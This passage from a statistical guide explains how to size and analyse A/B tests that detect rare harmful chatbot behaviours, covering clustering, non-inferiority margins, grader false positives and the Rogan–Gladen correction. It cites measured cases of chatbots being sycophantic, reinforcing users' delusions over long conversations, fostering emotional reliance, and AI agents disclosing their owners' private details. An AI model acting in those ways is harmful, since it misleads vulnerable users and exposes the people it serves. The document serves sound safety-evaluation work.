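Rates per conversation fall in between, and they depend on how long conversations are. Claude's rate for severe distortion of beliefs is 76 per 100,000 conversations, and ChatGPT's mental health rate is 5.2 per 100,000 replies. The first number is about 15 times the second, but a conversation can contain many replies. If a conversation contained 10 replies and each had an independent 5.2 in 100,000 chance of feeding a delusion, about 52 in 100,000 conversations would contain at least one such reply (own arithmetic).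 The Claude category also includes fabricated information, so the figures cannot be used to rank the two chatbots.

Bad replies aren't independent. Sharma and colleagues found that in most conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, the problem escalated as the user built on what Claude had already endorsed. One group of severe cases involved 30 to 50 or more exchanges about surveillance and persecution. Such a conversation can count as dozens of bad replies in a per-reply rate, but as only one case in a per-conversation rate and at most one person in a per-user rate. If a new version made these conversations longer but no more common, only the per-reply rate would rise. Before a test, a company therefore has to choose whether to count replies, conversations or users, based on which changes it wants to detect.

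### Failure rates on selected prompts

Companies also publish much higher failure rates from tests on difficult prompts. OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" evaluations use real prompts that previously made a model misbehave. GPT-5.4 gave an unsafe reply to 16.9% of those about violence, but the rate for the same category in ordinary use was 13.7 per 100,000. The test rate was about 1,200 times the ordinary rate for violence, about 350 times for self-harm, and about 60 times for sexual content (own arithmetic). Because these ratios differ so much, no single correction could convert test scores into base rates.

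The tests can also give the wrong impression of whether a behavior is becoming more common. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the failure rate on violent wrongdoing prompts rose from 2.1% to 2.9%, while the rate in ordinary use fell from 24.9 to 15.9 per 100,000. For extremism, both versions had a failure rate of 0.0% on the difficult prompts, while the rate in ordinary use rose several-fold.

The same caution applies to sycophancy. OpenAI's offline score of 0.145 for GPT-4o comes from messages that resemble real traffic but could elicit a bad reply. Anthropic's stress test of newer models starts from conversations in which earlier versions of Claude had already been sycophantic, and has the new model continue them as though it had written those replies. This is a reasonable way to compare models on hard cases, which produce enough failures to count. But a company that used such a score as its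 base rate would plan a live test that was far too small.

### Week-to-week variation within one version

The rate of a behavior can change while the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues compared how much weekly rates varied within each deployment with how much they changed between consecutive deployments. For the median category, the rate varied more from week to week under one version than it changed when the next version replaced it. Above the 75th percentile, the changes between versions were larger than the weekly variation, so the largest changes tended to come with a new version. The comparison excludes GPT-5.4 because its data cover too short a period.

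Some of this weekly variation is probably sampling noise. The GPT-5.2 sample comes to about 27,000 conversations a week, which would contain one or two self-harm cases on average (own arithmetic), so a week with none followed by a week with three would not be unusual. OpenAI also updated the system prompt and made other adjustments during deployments, so the version wasn't strictly constant. Some real variation is still likely, because users bring different problems during holidays, exams and frightening news, and the mix of topics affects the overall rate. In the Claude study, about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those on software development.

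A before-and-after comparison counts all of this variation as an effect of the new model. Suppose emotional reliance occurs in 20 of every 100,000 replies in December, and lonelier users push it to 30 in January, just as the company releases a new version that behaves no differently. If the company grades 700,000 replies from each month, it will find about 140 cases and then about 210, a highly significant rise (own arithmetic). A larger sample would make the wrong conclusion look more certain. An A/B test would split the lonelier users at random between two arms running at the same time, so both arms would show a rate of about 30 per 100,000. The test would correctly find little or no difference, although its result would strictly apply only to traffic like January's.

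Sharma and colleagues examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential for distortion became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025, shortly after the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. A shift toward riskier topics can't fully explain this, because the rate also rose within those topics. But the researchers couldn't attribute the rise to any single cause. The rate climbed over several months instead of jumping at the release, and users may have become more willing to discuss their troubles, or different people may have started leaving ratings. If Anthropic had kept a random group of users on the previous models for those months and graded both groups' conversations, it could have estimated how much of the rise came from the new models.

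ChatGPT's emotional reliance rate rose from 12.6 with GPT-5.2 to 32.1 with GPT-5.4, but the cause is uncertain because the GPT-5.2 conversations date from December 11 to January 31 and the GPT-5.4 conversations from two weeks in March. Before looking at GPT-5.4's real results, Williams and colleagues had it answer old GPT-5.2 conversations and predicted a rate of only 10.6. The new model may have behaved differently in live use than in that simulation, or people may have come to it with different needs. Sampling error can't explain the jump, but these figures can't show how much of it the new model caused.

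## How many conversations a test needs

An A/B test would need about 92,000 graded replies per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in emotional reliance from 12.6 to 32.1 per 100,000 replies. For the same chance of detecting a rise from 5 to 5.5 per 100,000, it would need about 33 million per arm (own arithmetic). Both figures come from the same formula, which uses the two rates, the false alarm rate and the power. The calculations assume that the grader makes no mistakes and labels one reply per conversation, so the number of graded replies is also the number of conversations.

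### A formula for comparing two rates

Call the control arm's rate p₀, the treatment arm's rate p₁ and the number of graded replies in each arm n. A single reply either shows the behavior or doesn't, which gives it a variance of p(1 − p). Averaging over n independent replies divides that variance by n, and the variances of the two arms add up. The standard error of the measured difference is therefore

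SE = √( [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / n )

With a two-sided false alarm rate of 5%, the analyst reports a change if the measured difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. A true difference of exactly 1.96 standard errors would clear that threshold only half the time, because luck is as likely to lower the measurement as to raise it. For 80% power, the true difference must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold, since luck pulls a measurement down by more than that only 20% of the time. So p₁ − p₀ must equal 2.80 standard errors, and solving for n gives

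n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

The first factor is about 7.85. For 95% power, 1.64 replaces 0.84, which raises the factor to 13.0 and increases the required sample by about two-thirds (own arithmetic).

*All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing* (Zhou, Lu and Shallah, 2023) gives a version that computes the variance from the average of the two rates. It also gives the rule of thumb that many analysts use, n ≈ 16 × variance / difference², where 16 is twice 7.85, rounded up. For rare behaviors the two versions are almost identical.

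When a behavior is rare, 1 − p is so close to 1 that one can leave it out. If r is the relative rise, so that r = 1 means a doubling and r = 0.1 means a 10% rise, then p₁ = p₀(1 + r) and the formula shrinks to

n ≈ 7.85 × (2 + r) / (p₀ × r²)

Halving the base rate doubles the required sample, and halving the rise roughly quadruples it. Miller warned marketers about the first effect, calculating that a test to detect a 10% relative rise needs about 1,600 people per arm when half of all visitors buy something, but about 1.6 million when one in a thousand does. A behavior that appears in 5 of every 100,000 replies is 20 times rarer than his most extreme example.

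### Why the number of cases matters most

Multiplying n by p₀ gives the expected number of cases in the control arm, 7.85 × (2 + r) / r², which does not depend on the base rate. To detect a doubling of any rare behavior, a test needs enough replies to produce about 24 cases in the control arm. Detecting a 50% rise takes about 79 control cases, and a 10% rise about 1,650. A rarer behavior requires the company to grade more replies to find the same number of cases.

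The table gives the number of graded replies each arm needs for 80% power and a two-sided false alarm rate of 5% (own arithmetic). The first three base rates are close to GPT-5.4's rates for mental health, emotional reliance and fabricated facts, and the fourth is the 10% flattery rate from the earlier example.

| Base rate per 100,000 turns | Doubling | 50% rise | 10% rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 471,000 | 1.6 million | 33 million |
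| 30 | 78,500 | 262,000 | 5.5 million |
| 300 | 7,800 | 26,000 | 548,000 |
| 10,000 | 196 | 683 | 14,750 |

The number of cases matters because the random variation in a count of rare, independent events is about the square root of the count. Suppose the expected counts are 24 cases in the control arm and 47 in the treatment arm. The difference between them typically varies by about 8 by chance, so the treatment arm needs roughly 17 more cases than the control arm for a significant result. It will have about 23 more on average, which leaves some room for bad luck. For a 10% rise from 1,650 to 1,815 cases, the chance variation is about 59 and the threshold is 115. The expected 165 extra cases exceed that threshold by a similar margin relative to the chance variation (own arithmetic). Adding a million programming conversations to such a test would add almost no power, because few of them could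 feed a delusion.

Williams and colleagues had 200,000 graded conversations for GPT-5.2 and 700,000 for GPT-5.4. If each arm of an A/B test had 200,000, the minimum detectable effect for a behavior with a base rate of 5 per 100,000 would be a rise to 13.5 per 100,000. With 700,000 per arm, it would be a rise to 9 per 100,000, and the test would have less than an even chance of detecting a 50% rise (own arithmetic).

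Some of the measured changes between versions were large enough for a test of that size to detect, and others were much too small. Detecting the rise in hateful replies from 17.8 to 39.0 per 100,000 would take about 99,000 replies per arm. The rise in the mental health category from 3.5 to 5.2 would take 2.4 million, and the apparent fall in self-harm replies from 5.1 to 3.7 would take 3.5 million. Improvements are harder to confirm than deteriorations of the same proportion because they leave fewer cases to count. Detecting a fall from 5 to 2.5 takes 942,000 replies per arm, twice as many as a rise from 5 to 10 (own arithmetic).

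Companies often report a percentage change instead of a difference, which can increase the sample a test needs. Zhou and colleagues point out that calculating a percentage change means dividing by the control rate, which is itself uncertain. They found that testing for a 10% relative rise this way takes about 10.5% more data than testing the difference. By the same reasoning, testing for a doubling of a rare behavior would take twice the sample. Analysts can avoid most of this increase by testing the logarithm of the ratio between the two rates, which takes about 25 control cases, compared with 24 for the difference (own arithmetic).

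### Samples with few cases or none

A small test of a rare behavior may well find no cases. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) addresses the same problem in surgery. Surgeons were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or no complications, and Eypasch and colleagues reminded them that a complication could still be fairly common. If a complication has not occurred in n patients, the upper 95% confidence limit for its probability is about 3/n, provided n is above 30.

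The 3 comes from finding how high the rate must be before seeing no cases would be surprising. If each reply has probability p of showing the behavior, the chance of no cases in n replies is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving gives p ≈ 3.0/n. This "rule of three" gives a one-sided upper limit. For the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval, the 3 becomes 3.7 (own arithmetic).

Suppose a company grades 14,750 replies per arm, the number that was enough for flattery, and finds none that feeds a delusion. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the true rate is 20 per 100,000, about four times the rate that Williams and colleagues measured for GPT-5.4. To lower the limit to 5 per 100,000, the company would need 60,000 replies with no cases. If the true rate were 5 per 100,000, a sample of that size would contain no cases only one time in 20 (own arithmetic).

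The rule of three also assumes that a reviewer would recognize a case on sight. Williams and colleagues were more cautious when they searched GPT-5.4's conversations for kinds of misbehavior that nobody had described before. They assumed that their audit would notice a new kind only if it appeared at least 10 times, and they set the total risk of missing any of up to 10 new kinds at 5%. Under these assumptions, about 700,000 conversations could rule out only new behaviors with a rate of at least 2.86 per 100,000, which corresponds to about 20 expected cases. The rule of three would have given a threshold of 0.43 per 100,000 (own arithmetic).

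If both arms contain only a few cases, formulas based on the standard error become unreliable, because small counts don't follow the bell curve that the formulas assume. An exact test calculates the probabilities of the possible counts directly. If the behavior is rare, the arms are the same size and the versions behave the same, each case is like a coin toss, equally likely to fall in either arm. Five cases then have a 6.3% chance of all landing in the same arm. This is above 5%, so no split of five cases can be significant. Six cases have a 3.1% chance of all landing in the same arm, so six to none is the smallest significant result. With 10 cases in total, the split has to be nine to one or more extreme (own arithmetic).

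A company that plans to use an exact test should grade about 10% more replies than the table gives for a doubling. If a behavior never occurs under the old version, the test needs at least six cases from the new version to detect a change. With 471,000 replies per arm, the new version would have to show the behavior in about 1.7 of every 100,000 replies for an 80% chance of that many cases (own arithmetic). For some behaviors, a single case is enough reason to stop the release, for example if a chatbot that has never given anyone instructions for making a nerve agent does so during the test.

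### Small treatment arms

For a fixed total number of participants and equal variances, the standard error is smallest when the arms are the same size, according to *Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation* (2024). But a small treatment arm limits exposure to the untested model. Zhou and colleagues argue that control data usually cost little and don't hurt anyone's experience, so the treatment arm's size is often the constraint.

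If the company grades k control replies for every treatment reply, the treatment arm needs

n₁ ≈ 7.85 × (1 + r + 1/k) / (p₀ × r²)

Detecting a doubling from 5 per 100,000 takes 471,000 replies per arm when the arms are equal in size. With four control replies per treatment reply, the treatment arm shrinks to 353,000, but the total rises from 942,000 to 1.8 million. Even an unlimited control arm would only reduce the treatment arm to 314,000, because the treatment arm's own count would still be uncertain (own arithmetic). Extra control data can therefore cut the number of treatment replies by up to a third, and most of that reduction comes from the first few control replies per treatment reply.

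A very small treatment arm mainly makes a test take longer. *SQR* (2018) reports that LinkedIn's experiments usually start with a small percentage of traffic and "ramp up" in stages. In 2015 its employees used over 300 sequences of stages, with an average of four stages per experiment. Suppose a service produces a million replies a day and gives the new version 1% of them at first. Even with all the other replies in the control arm, the treatment arm would need about 32 days to collect enough replies to detect a doubling from 5 per 100,000. An even split would take about one day (own arithmetic).

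A first stage that sends 1% of traffic to the new version for one day can catch a version that crashes or writes gibberish. In those 10,000 replies, ones that feed a user's delusions would appear 0.5 times on average if their rate had not changed and once if it had doubled (own arithmetic). Finding none in the first stage is therefore very weak evidence that the rate has not risen, and each later stage needs its own calculation.

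The test can also cause harm. Because power depends on the number of bad replies, a test with equal arms and 80% power to detect a doubling will produce about 24 extra bad replies if the rate does double, whatever the base rate. The number is about 39 for a 50% rise and about 165 for a 10% rise (own arithmetic). Releasing the new version to everyone without a test would produce many more. On the hypothetical service with 100 million replies a day, a doubling from 5 per 100,000 would add 24 bad replies every seven minutes (own arithmetic).

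### Several conversations from one user

The formulas treat every graded reply as independent, but each user may contribute many conversations. A person who believes that the government is sending them messages through the television will probably mention it more than once, so 20 conversations with that person provide less information than 20 conversations with different people.

Statisticians measure this similarity with the intracluster correlation, ρ. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* describes it as the share of the total variance that lies between clusters. In a chatbot test, the clusters are users. ρ is 0 if conversations from the same user are no more alike than conversations from different users, and 1 if each user's conversations are all the same.

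If m conversations from one user were independent, the variance of their total would be m times the variance of one. Each conversation is also correlated with the other m − 1, which multiplies the variance by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 20 conversations per user and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 2.9. The test for a doubling then needs 1.37 million graded conversations per arm instead of 471,000, and about 68,000 users per arm to supply them (own arithmetic).

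For a rare behavior, ρ is roughly the chance that one of a user's conversations shows the behavior if another one does. If ρ = 0.1 and one of a user's 20 conversations shows the behavior, each of the other 19 has about a 10% chance of showing it too. That user then has 2.9 such conversations on average, including the first (own arithmetic). The design effect is this average number of cases that occur together.

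Medical data suggest that a correlation of 0.1 may be too high for rare outcomes. *Intraclass correlation coefficients in the Brazilian network for surveillance* reports that the correlation tends to fall as an outcome becomes rarer. It cites five community trials in which the correlation for maternal death ranged from 0 to 0.00051, though estimates for outcomes this rare are unlikely to be reliable. However, the clusters in those trials were whole communities of about 4,000 to 28,000 people, whereas a cluster in a chatbot test is one user's conversations. These may be more strongly correlated, because a user's beliefs and mood can easily last for weeks.

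OpenAI's figures for users with signs of psychosis or mania give some support to a ρ near 0.1. The rough estimate that seven of an affected user's 50 messages show such signs implies a ρ of at least 0.12 (own arithmetic). But this estimate describes users' messages, not faulty replies, so it shows only that 0.1 is not absurd. A behavior such as misusing the browser as a calculator may be spread much more evenly across users.

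A company can estimate ρ from past conversations, but according to *How should a cluster randomized trial be analyzed?*, such estimates are often very imprecise, especially with few clusters. For yes-or-no outcomes, ρ also depends on how common the outcome is, so a company can't use a value measured for flattery in a test about self-harm.

The simplest precaution is to grade one conversation per user, which removes the problem if the company has enough users. With 100,000 users per arm and ρ = 0.1, the company would have to grade eight conversations from each user, or about 800,000 per arm. With fewer than about 47,000 users per arm, no number of conversations would be enough, because at ρ = 0.1 one user's conversations can never provide more information than 10 independent conversations (own arithmetic). Running the test longer therefore has diminishing returns. Going from five conversations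 per user to 20 quadruples the data but adds only about as much information as doubling the number of users.

Zhou and colleagues at Apple avoid choosing a value for ρ. They take a past period as long as the planned test, count each user's sessions and how many of them had the outcome, and calculate the variance of each count across users and the covariance between the two. The period must match the test's length because the number of sessions per user grows with duration. On real data, their method lengthened one planned test from one week to four, with 10% of traffic in both cases.

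Ignoring the clustering also causes false alarms. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues with an average of five sessions per user, tests that used the standard sample size had a false alarm rate of 11.4% instead of 5%. With 20 sessions per user, the rate was 26%. In a chatbot test, one distressed person with 12 bad conversations can create an apparent difference between the arms. Before trusting a difference, an analyst should check how many users the bad conversations came from.

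### Adjusting for users' earlier behavior

Random assignment can put slightly more heavy users in one arm by chance. Many companies correct for this with CUPED (Controlled-experiment Using Pre-Experiment Data). The analyst takes the difference between an arm's pre-experiment average and the pre-experiment average for all users, multiplies it by a coefficient, and subtracts the result from the arm's average during the experiment (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026, *Ensuring Trustworthy Online A/B Testing*). The best coefficient depends on how strongly users' earlier and later behavior are correlated.

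Spotify's *Lesson 8*, part of a course on experiments, explains that the method multiplies the variance by 1 minus the square of the correlation between earlier and later behavior. A correlation of 0.7 therefore roughly halves both the variance and the required sample. Spotify commonly gets variance reductions of 50–80% for listening time, because people who listened a lot last week tend to listen a lot this week. For sparser outcomes, such as buying a subscription, it typically gets 20–30%.

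The adjustment will usually help much less with rare chatbot behaviors than with subscriptions. Suppose the company grades one conversation per user before the test and one during it, and that a user with a bad earlier conversation has a 10% chance of a bad later one. The correlation is then about 0.1, and the adjustment reduces the required sample by 1%. The reduction would reach the lower end of Spotify's range for sparse outcomes only if about 45% of users with a bad earlier conversation also had a bad later one (own arithmetic).

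Better predictions of which users will produce cases don't help much either. If a company knew in advance which 1% of users would produce every case, 99.5% of those users' conversations would still be fine at a base rate of 5 per 100,000. With one graded conversation per user, this knowledge would remove only about 0.5% of the variance (own arithmetic). Almost all of the uncertainty is about whether a vulnerable person gets a bad reply during the test, which earlier data can't determine.

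Behavior that recurs in the same people is an exception. If ρ = 0.1 reflected lasting differences between users, and the company graded 20 conversations per user both before and during the test, the correlation between the two totals would be about 0.69. CUPED would then cut the variance almost in half, mostly by removing variance that clustering adds (own arithmetic). But the company would have to pay for twice as much grading, whereas Spotify already has its listening records. The method also would not predict a crisis that starts during the test.

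*Improving Sensitivity in A/B Tests* (2025) adds that many experiments have no earlier data, or only earlier data unrelated to the outcome. New users, for example, have no history. Zhang and colleagues report that one common version of the adjustment more than tripled the standard error in about 0.1% of ByteDance's experiments, though versions that estimate the coefficient separately for each arm avoid this.

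### Testing whether harm stays below a limit

The usual test assumes that nothing has changed unless the data show otherwise. This is an odd default for a safety question, because a new version passes unless there is evidence of harm. A company that grades too few replies will usually find no significant rise in harmful ones, so the less it spends on the test, the more likely a harmful version is to pass.

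A non-inferiority test assumes that the new version is worse by at least a set margin. The version passes only if the data make a deterioration that large implausible, meaning that the upper end of the confidence interval for the increase in the unwanted behavior's rate is below the margin. With too few replies, the interval is too wide for the version to pass.

In the flattery example, with 2,000 replies per arm and equal measured rates, the interval extended to a rise of 1.9 percentage points, so the new version would have failed a non-inferiority test with a one-point margin. With 14,750 replies per arm, a version with an unchanged flattery rate would pass about 82% of the time (own arithmetic).

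*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) explains how Spotify tests "guardrail" metrics, which should not get worse while the company tries to improve something else. For example, an experiment meant to increase music listening might have podcast listening as a guardrail. Spotify chooses the sample size for the guardrail test by assuming that the true change is zero, since it wants harmless versions to pass. It also runs a "deterioration" test on every success and guardrail metric to check for a significant change in the wrong direction.

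The two tests serve different purposes, and a chatbot company could use both. If the deterioration test finds a rise and the non-inferiority test can't rule out a serious one, the company has a strong reason to stop. If neither result is significant, the A/B test included too few conversations to tell. If both are significant, the behavior has become more common, but by less than the margin.

Ruling out a rise takes somewhat more data than detecting one of the same size. The logarithm of the ratio between two rare rates has a variance of about one divided by the number of control cases plus one divided by the number of treatment cases. If the true rates are equal, ruling out a proportional rise of M therefore requires about 15.7 / [ln(1 + M)]² cases per arm for 80% power, with a 2.5% chance of passing a version that is worse by exactly M. Ruling out a doubling takes about 33 cases per arm,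 or 653,000 replies per arm at a rate of 5 per 100,000. At the same rate, ruling out a 50% rise takes 1.9 million replies per arm, and a 10% rise takes 35 million (own arithmetic).

Because a larger margin requires fewer conversations, a company has an incentive to choose a generous one. A test with a margin of 100% is feasible, but on the hypothetical service with 100 million replies a day, that margin means accepting up to 5,000 more replies a day that feed someone's delusion. The company should choose the margin based on how much additional harm it would tolerate, before looking at the results. If it can't run a large enough test for that margin, an A/B test won't provide the assurance it wants.

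A margin also allows gradual drift. If each new version's rate may be up to 50% higher than the previous version's, five successive versions could each pass and together raise the rate by a factor of 7.6 (own arithmetic). The company can prevent this by comparing every version with the same old version or by setting a fixed limit on the rate.

### When a missed harm costs more than a false alarm

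Like the 80% power target, the 5% false alarm rate is a convention that may suit a release decision poorly. A false alarm might mean a week's delay and some extra grading, while a missed doubling of unsafe advice on self-harm could affect people until somebody notices it. If missing a shift like that is much worse than a false alarm, it makes sense to accept a higher false alarm rate.

A safety test can look only for rises, since a fall in harmful replies is no reason to stop. Allowing more false alarms lowers the threshold and raises the power without any more data. With 471,000 replies per arm, the trade-off for a doubling from 5 per 100,000 is roughly as follows (own arithmetic):

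| False alarm rate, rises only | Chance of missing a doubling |
|---|---|
| 2.5% | 20% |
| 5% | 12% |
| 10% | 6% |
| 20% | 2.5% |

The first row is the ordinary two-sided 5% test, in which half of the false alarms are apparent falls. The best row depends on how bad each kind of error is and on how often new versions are actually harmful. Suppose one version in 10 doubles the rate and the others don't change it. Moving from the first row to the last prevents 1.75 missed doublings per 100 versions but adds almost 16 false alarms. The looser test is therefore better if a missed doubling is more than nine times as bad as a false alarm (own arithmetic). That threshold seems low for advice that might contribute to a suicide.

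There are reasonable objections to such a loose test. A new version may give better medical answers or handle other crises better, in which case delaying it also harms users. A company that tracks 20 behaviors would see four false alarms per release on average, even if nothing had changed. People who have seen a few dozen false alarms tend to stop taking them seriously, and if everyone ignores the test, real shifts will go unnoticed too.

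Testing again after an alarm, instead of rejecting the release automatically, solves much of the problem. Suppose the company uses the 20% threshold, grades a fresh sample of the same size after an alarm, and blocks the release only if that sample also raises an alarm at the same threshold. The combined false alarm rate is then 4%, and the chance of detecting a doubling is about 95%. An unchanged version needs the second sample only one time in five, so the test takes about 565,000 replies per arm on average. A single test with the same two error rates would always need about 690,000 (own arithmetic).

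## How grader mistakes distort rare rates

The sample sizes so far are for a grader that never makes mistakes. Real graders miss some bad replies and flag some good ones. When a behavior is rare, false flags usually distort the results more than misses do, because there are so many good replies. A test can need 14 times as many replies if its grader wrongly flags one good reply in a thousand.

### Sensitivity and specificity

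A grader's sensitivity is the share of real cases that it flags, and its specificity is the share of other replies that it correctly leaves unflagged. Suppose 5 of every 100,000 replies feed a user's delusion, and a grader has perfect sensitivity and 99.9% specificity. It flags all 5 real cases, plus about 100 (0.1%) of the other 99,995 replies by mistake. The measured rate is therefore about 105 per 100,000, and fewer than 5% of the flags are real cases.

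A grader with 99.9% specificity is less accurate overall than a program that passes every reply without checking it, which would be right 99.995% of the time. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

If a new version doubles the true rate from 5 to 10 per 100,000 replies, the reported rate rises only from 105 to 110. Five extra cases are hard to detect against the random variation in 100 false flags, so the test needs about 6.8 million replies per arm for 80% power, instead of the 471,000 it would need without false flags. The table gives the same calculation for other graders (own arithmetic).

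| Sensitivity | Specificity | Reported rate before the doubling | Share of flags that are real | Replies per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 5 | 100% | 471,000 |
| 80% | 100% | 4 | 100% | 589,000 |
| 100% | 99.995% | 10 | 50% | 785,000 |
| 100% | 99.99% | 15 | 33% | 1.1 million |
| 100% | 99.9% | 105 | 4.8% | 6.8 million |
| 100% | 99% | 1,005 | 0.5% | 64 million |

Missing one real case in five distorts a rare rate far less than false flags can. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. Their system at Pinterest estimates each day what share of views went to content that breaks the site's rules. Missed cases can't lower the reported rate by more than the share missed. The relative error from false flags is roughly the false-positive rate (1 minus specificity) divided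 by the true rate, so it grows without limit as the behavior gets rarer. Pinterest therefore tunes its grader's instructions to minimize false flags while keeping sensitivity acceptable.

The grader in the example would report about 100 cases per 100,000 even if there were none. Williams and colleagues reported only 5.2 per 100,000 for the mental health category, so OpenAI's grader must be far more specific. Even if every one of those flags was false, its specificity was about 99.995% (own arithmetic). But we can't tell from the low rate how many of the roughly 36 flagged replies were real cases. One person could read all 36 in an afternoon, which would largely answer that question.

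### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If a company knows how often its grader errs, it can work backward from the reported rate to the true one. The reported rate has two parts, the real cases that the grader catches and the innocent replies that it flags:

reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

reported rate = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate

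and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen correction, after the two researchers who published it in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the correction assumes the grader is more likely to flag a real case than an innocent one. In the worked example, the corrected rate is (0.00105 + 0.999 − 1) / 0.999, or 5 per 100,000.

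Because the correction only subtracts one constant from the measured rate and divides by another, it removes the bias but not the noise. A test on corrected rates still needs 6.8 million replies per arm.

The correction also requires the company to know the specificity very precisely. If people check 10,000 innocent replies, they should find that the grader wrongly flagged about 10. If they find 11, the estimated false-positive rate is 110 per 100,000, and the corrected rate is minus 5. If they find nine, the corrected rate is 15, three times the truth. The count typically varies by about three, which moves the corrected rate by 32 per 100,000. Reducing that error to 1 per 100,000 would take 10 million human labels (own arithmetic). For flattery, with a true rate of 10%, an error of 32 per 100,000 would hardly matter. The correction becomes unstable when the true rate is well below the false-positive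 rate, because it then takes the difference between two large, nearly equal numbers, one of which is uncertain.

For this reason, Dobi and colleagues normally publish the uncorrected rate and track the grader's errors separately. As a rule of thumb, they apply the correction once the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. In the worked example, the false-positive rate is 95% of the measured rate, so the correction is badly needed but too imprecise to be useful.

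Several recent papers apply the correction to language-model graders, mostly for much more common outcomes. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 classified 65,704 pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers as similar or not. On 164 pairs with known answers, it correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. The paper's confidence intervals account for uncertainty in both figures. This method is sound for a common outcome, but 94 negatives are far too few for a rare one. Even if the grader had made no mistakes on them, the rule of three would put the upper limit on its false-positive rate at about 3,200 per 100,000 (own arithmetic).

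Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, try to use fewer human labels. They start with a small pilot, such as 10 positive and 10 negative examples, and then label more of whichever kind contributes more to the uncertainty. For a rare behavior, nearly all of the labels would go to negative examples, the replies without the behavior.

Some companies may be able to estimate a grader's false-positive rate without human labels by running it on replies they know don't contain the behavior. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) estimates its detector's false-positive rate from scientific papers of 2020–2022, which it treats as free of machine-written text. A chatbot company could similarly run its delusion grader on millions of routine programming conversations. But false flags are probably more common in emotional or strange conversations, so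 the rate measured on programming conversations would be too low.

### A second review of flagged replies

A better remedy for false flags is to check them. All the false positives are among the flagged replies, and there are few enough of those to read. With a million replies, the procedure works like this:

1. The first grader labels everything and flags 1,050 replies, of which 50 are real and 1,000 are false.
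2. A stricter reviewer, either a person or a slower model with a fuller definition, reads all 1,050. If the reviewer confirms every real case and wrongly confirms 1% of the false ones, 60 flags remain.
3. People read a random sample of the replies that the first grader passed, to look for missed cases.

The reported rate is now 6 per 100,000 instead of 105. Detecting a doubling takes about 534,000 replies per arm, and the stricter reviewer reads only about 1,150 flags across both arms (own arithmetic). The company can therefore deliberately make the first grader over-sensitive, since the second review will remove most of the extra flags.

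The savings depend on the second reviewer making different mistakes from the first. If the second reviewer also wrongly flags half of the odd but harmless replies that the first wrongly flagged, the test needs 3.6 million replies per arm (own arithmetic). Reviewers that use the same model with different prompts might well share that many errors.

Step 3 is difficult even with a large sample. If people read 10,000 unflagged replies and find no missed cases, the upper limit on the rate of missed cases is still 30 per 100,000, six times the true rate. Finding one missed case adds 10 per 100,000 to the estimate (own arithmetic). A sample this size can reveal that a grader misses a common kind of failure, but it can't measure a modest loss of sensitivity. Reading a larger share of the unflagged replies that seem risky, and weighting the results to account for this, makes the check more informative.

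*Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) checked both flagged and unflagged posts. Its grader looked for posts in which AI agents disclosed details about their owners. Human reviewers confirmed 463 of 600 flagged posts, or 77.2%. Of the grader's high-confidence flags, 12.0% were false, compared with 41.1% of its medium-confidence ones. Reviewers also found six disclosures among 361 unflagged posts, or 1.7%. The paper calls this the false negative rate and takes it as a sign that missed disclosures are rare. But a false negative rate is the share of disclosures that the grader missed, which can be much higher than the share of unflagged posts that were disclosures. If a grader with these results flagged 1% of all posts, it would miss about two-thirds of the disclosures (own arithmetic).

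Human reviewers also make mistakes, and they miss more positives when positives are rare. Epping and Caplin (2026) describe this "prevalence effect" in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*. In a field experiment on a medical labeling platform, they kept the share of abnormal cells at 20% but varied how often abnormal cells appeared among the examples that gave workers feedback. They recommend adjusting the share of positives in the feedback examples and asking people for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. Someone who reads thousands of harmless chatbot replies in a row is likely to stop expecting a bad one, so it seems wise to mix in some known bad replies.

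### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) combines machine labels on a large sample with human labels on a small random part of it. The estimate is

share the grader flags in the large sample + (share people flag − share the grader flags) in the small sample

Suppose a grader flags 14% of 100,000 replies as flattery. People label 1,000 of the 100,000 and find flattery in 10.5%, while the grader flags 14.5% of the same 1,000. The grader's rate is 4 percentage points too high on those 1,000, so the corrected estimate for the full sample is 14 − 4 = 10%.

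The method uses the small human-labeled sample to measure the grader's average error directly, without estimating sensitivity or specificity. The estimate is therefore right on average even if the grader is biased, as *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains. A tuned version, PPI++, weights the machine labels so that a poor grader has less influence. With a well-chosen weight, the estimate is at least as precise as one from the human labels alone.

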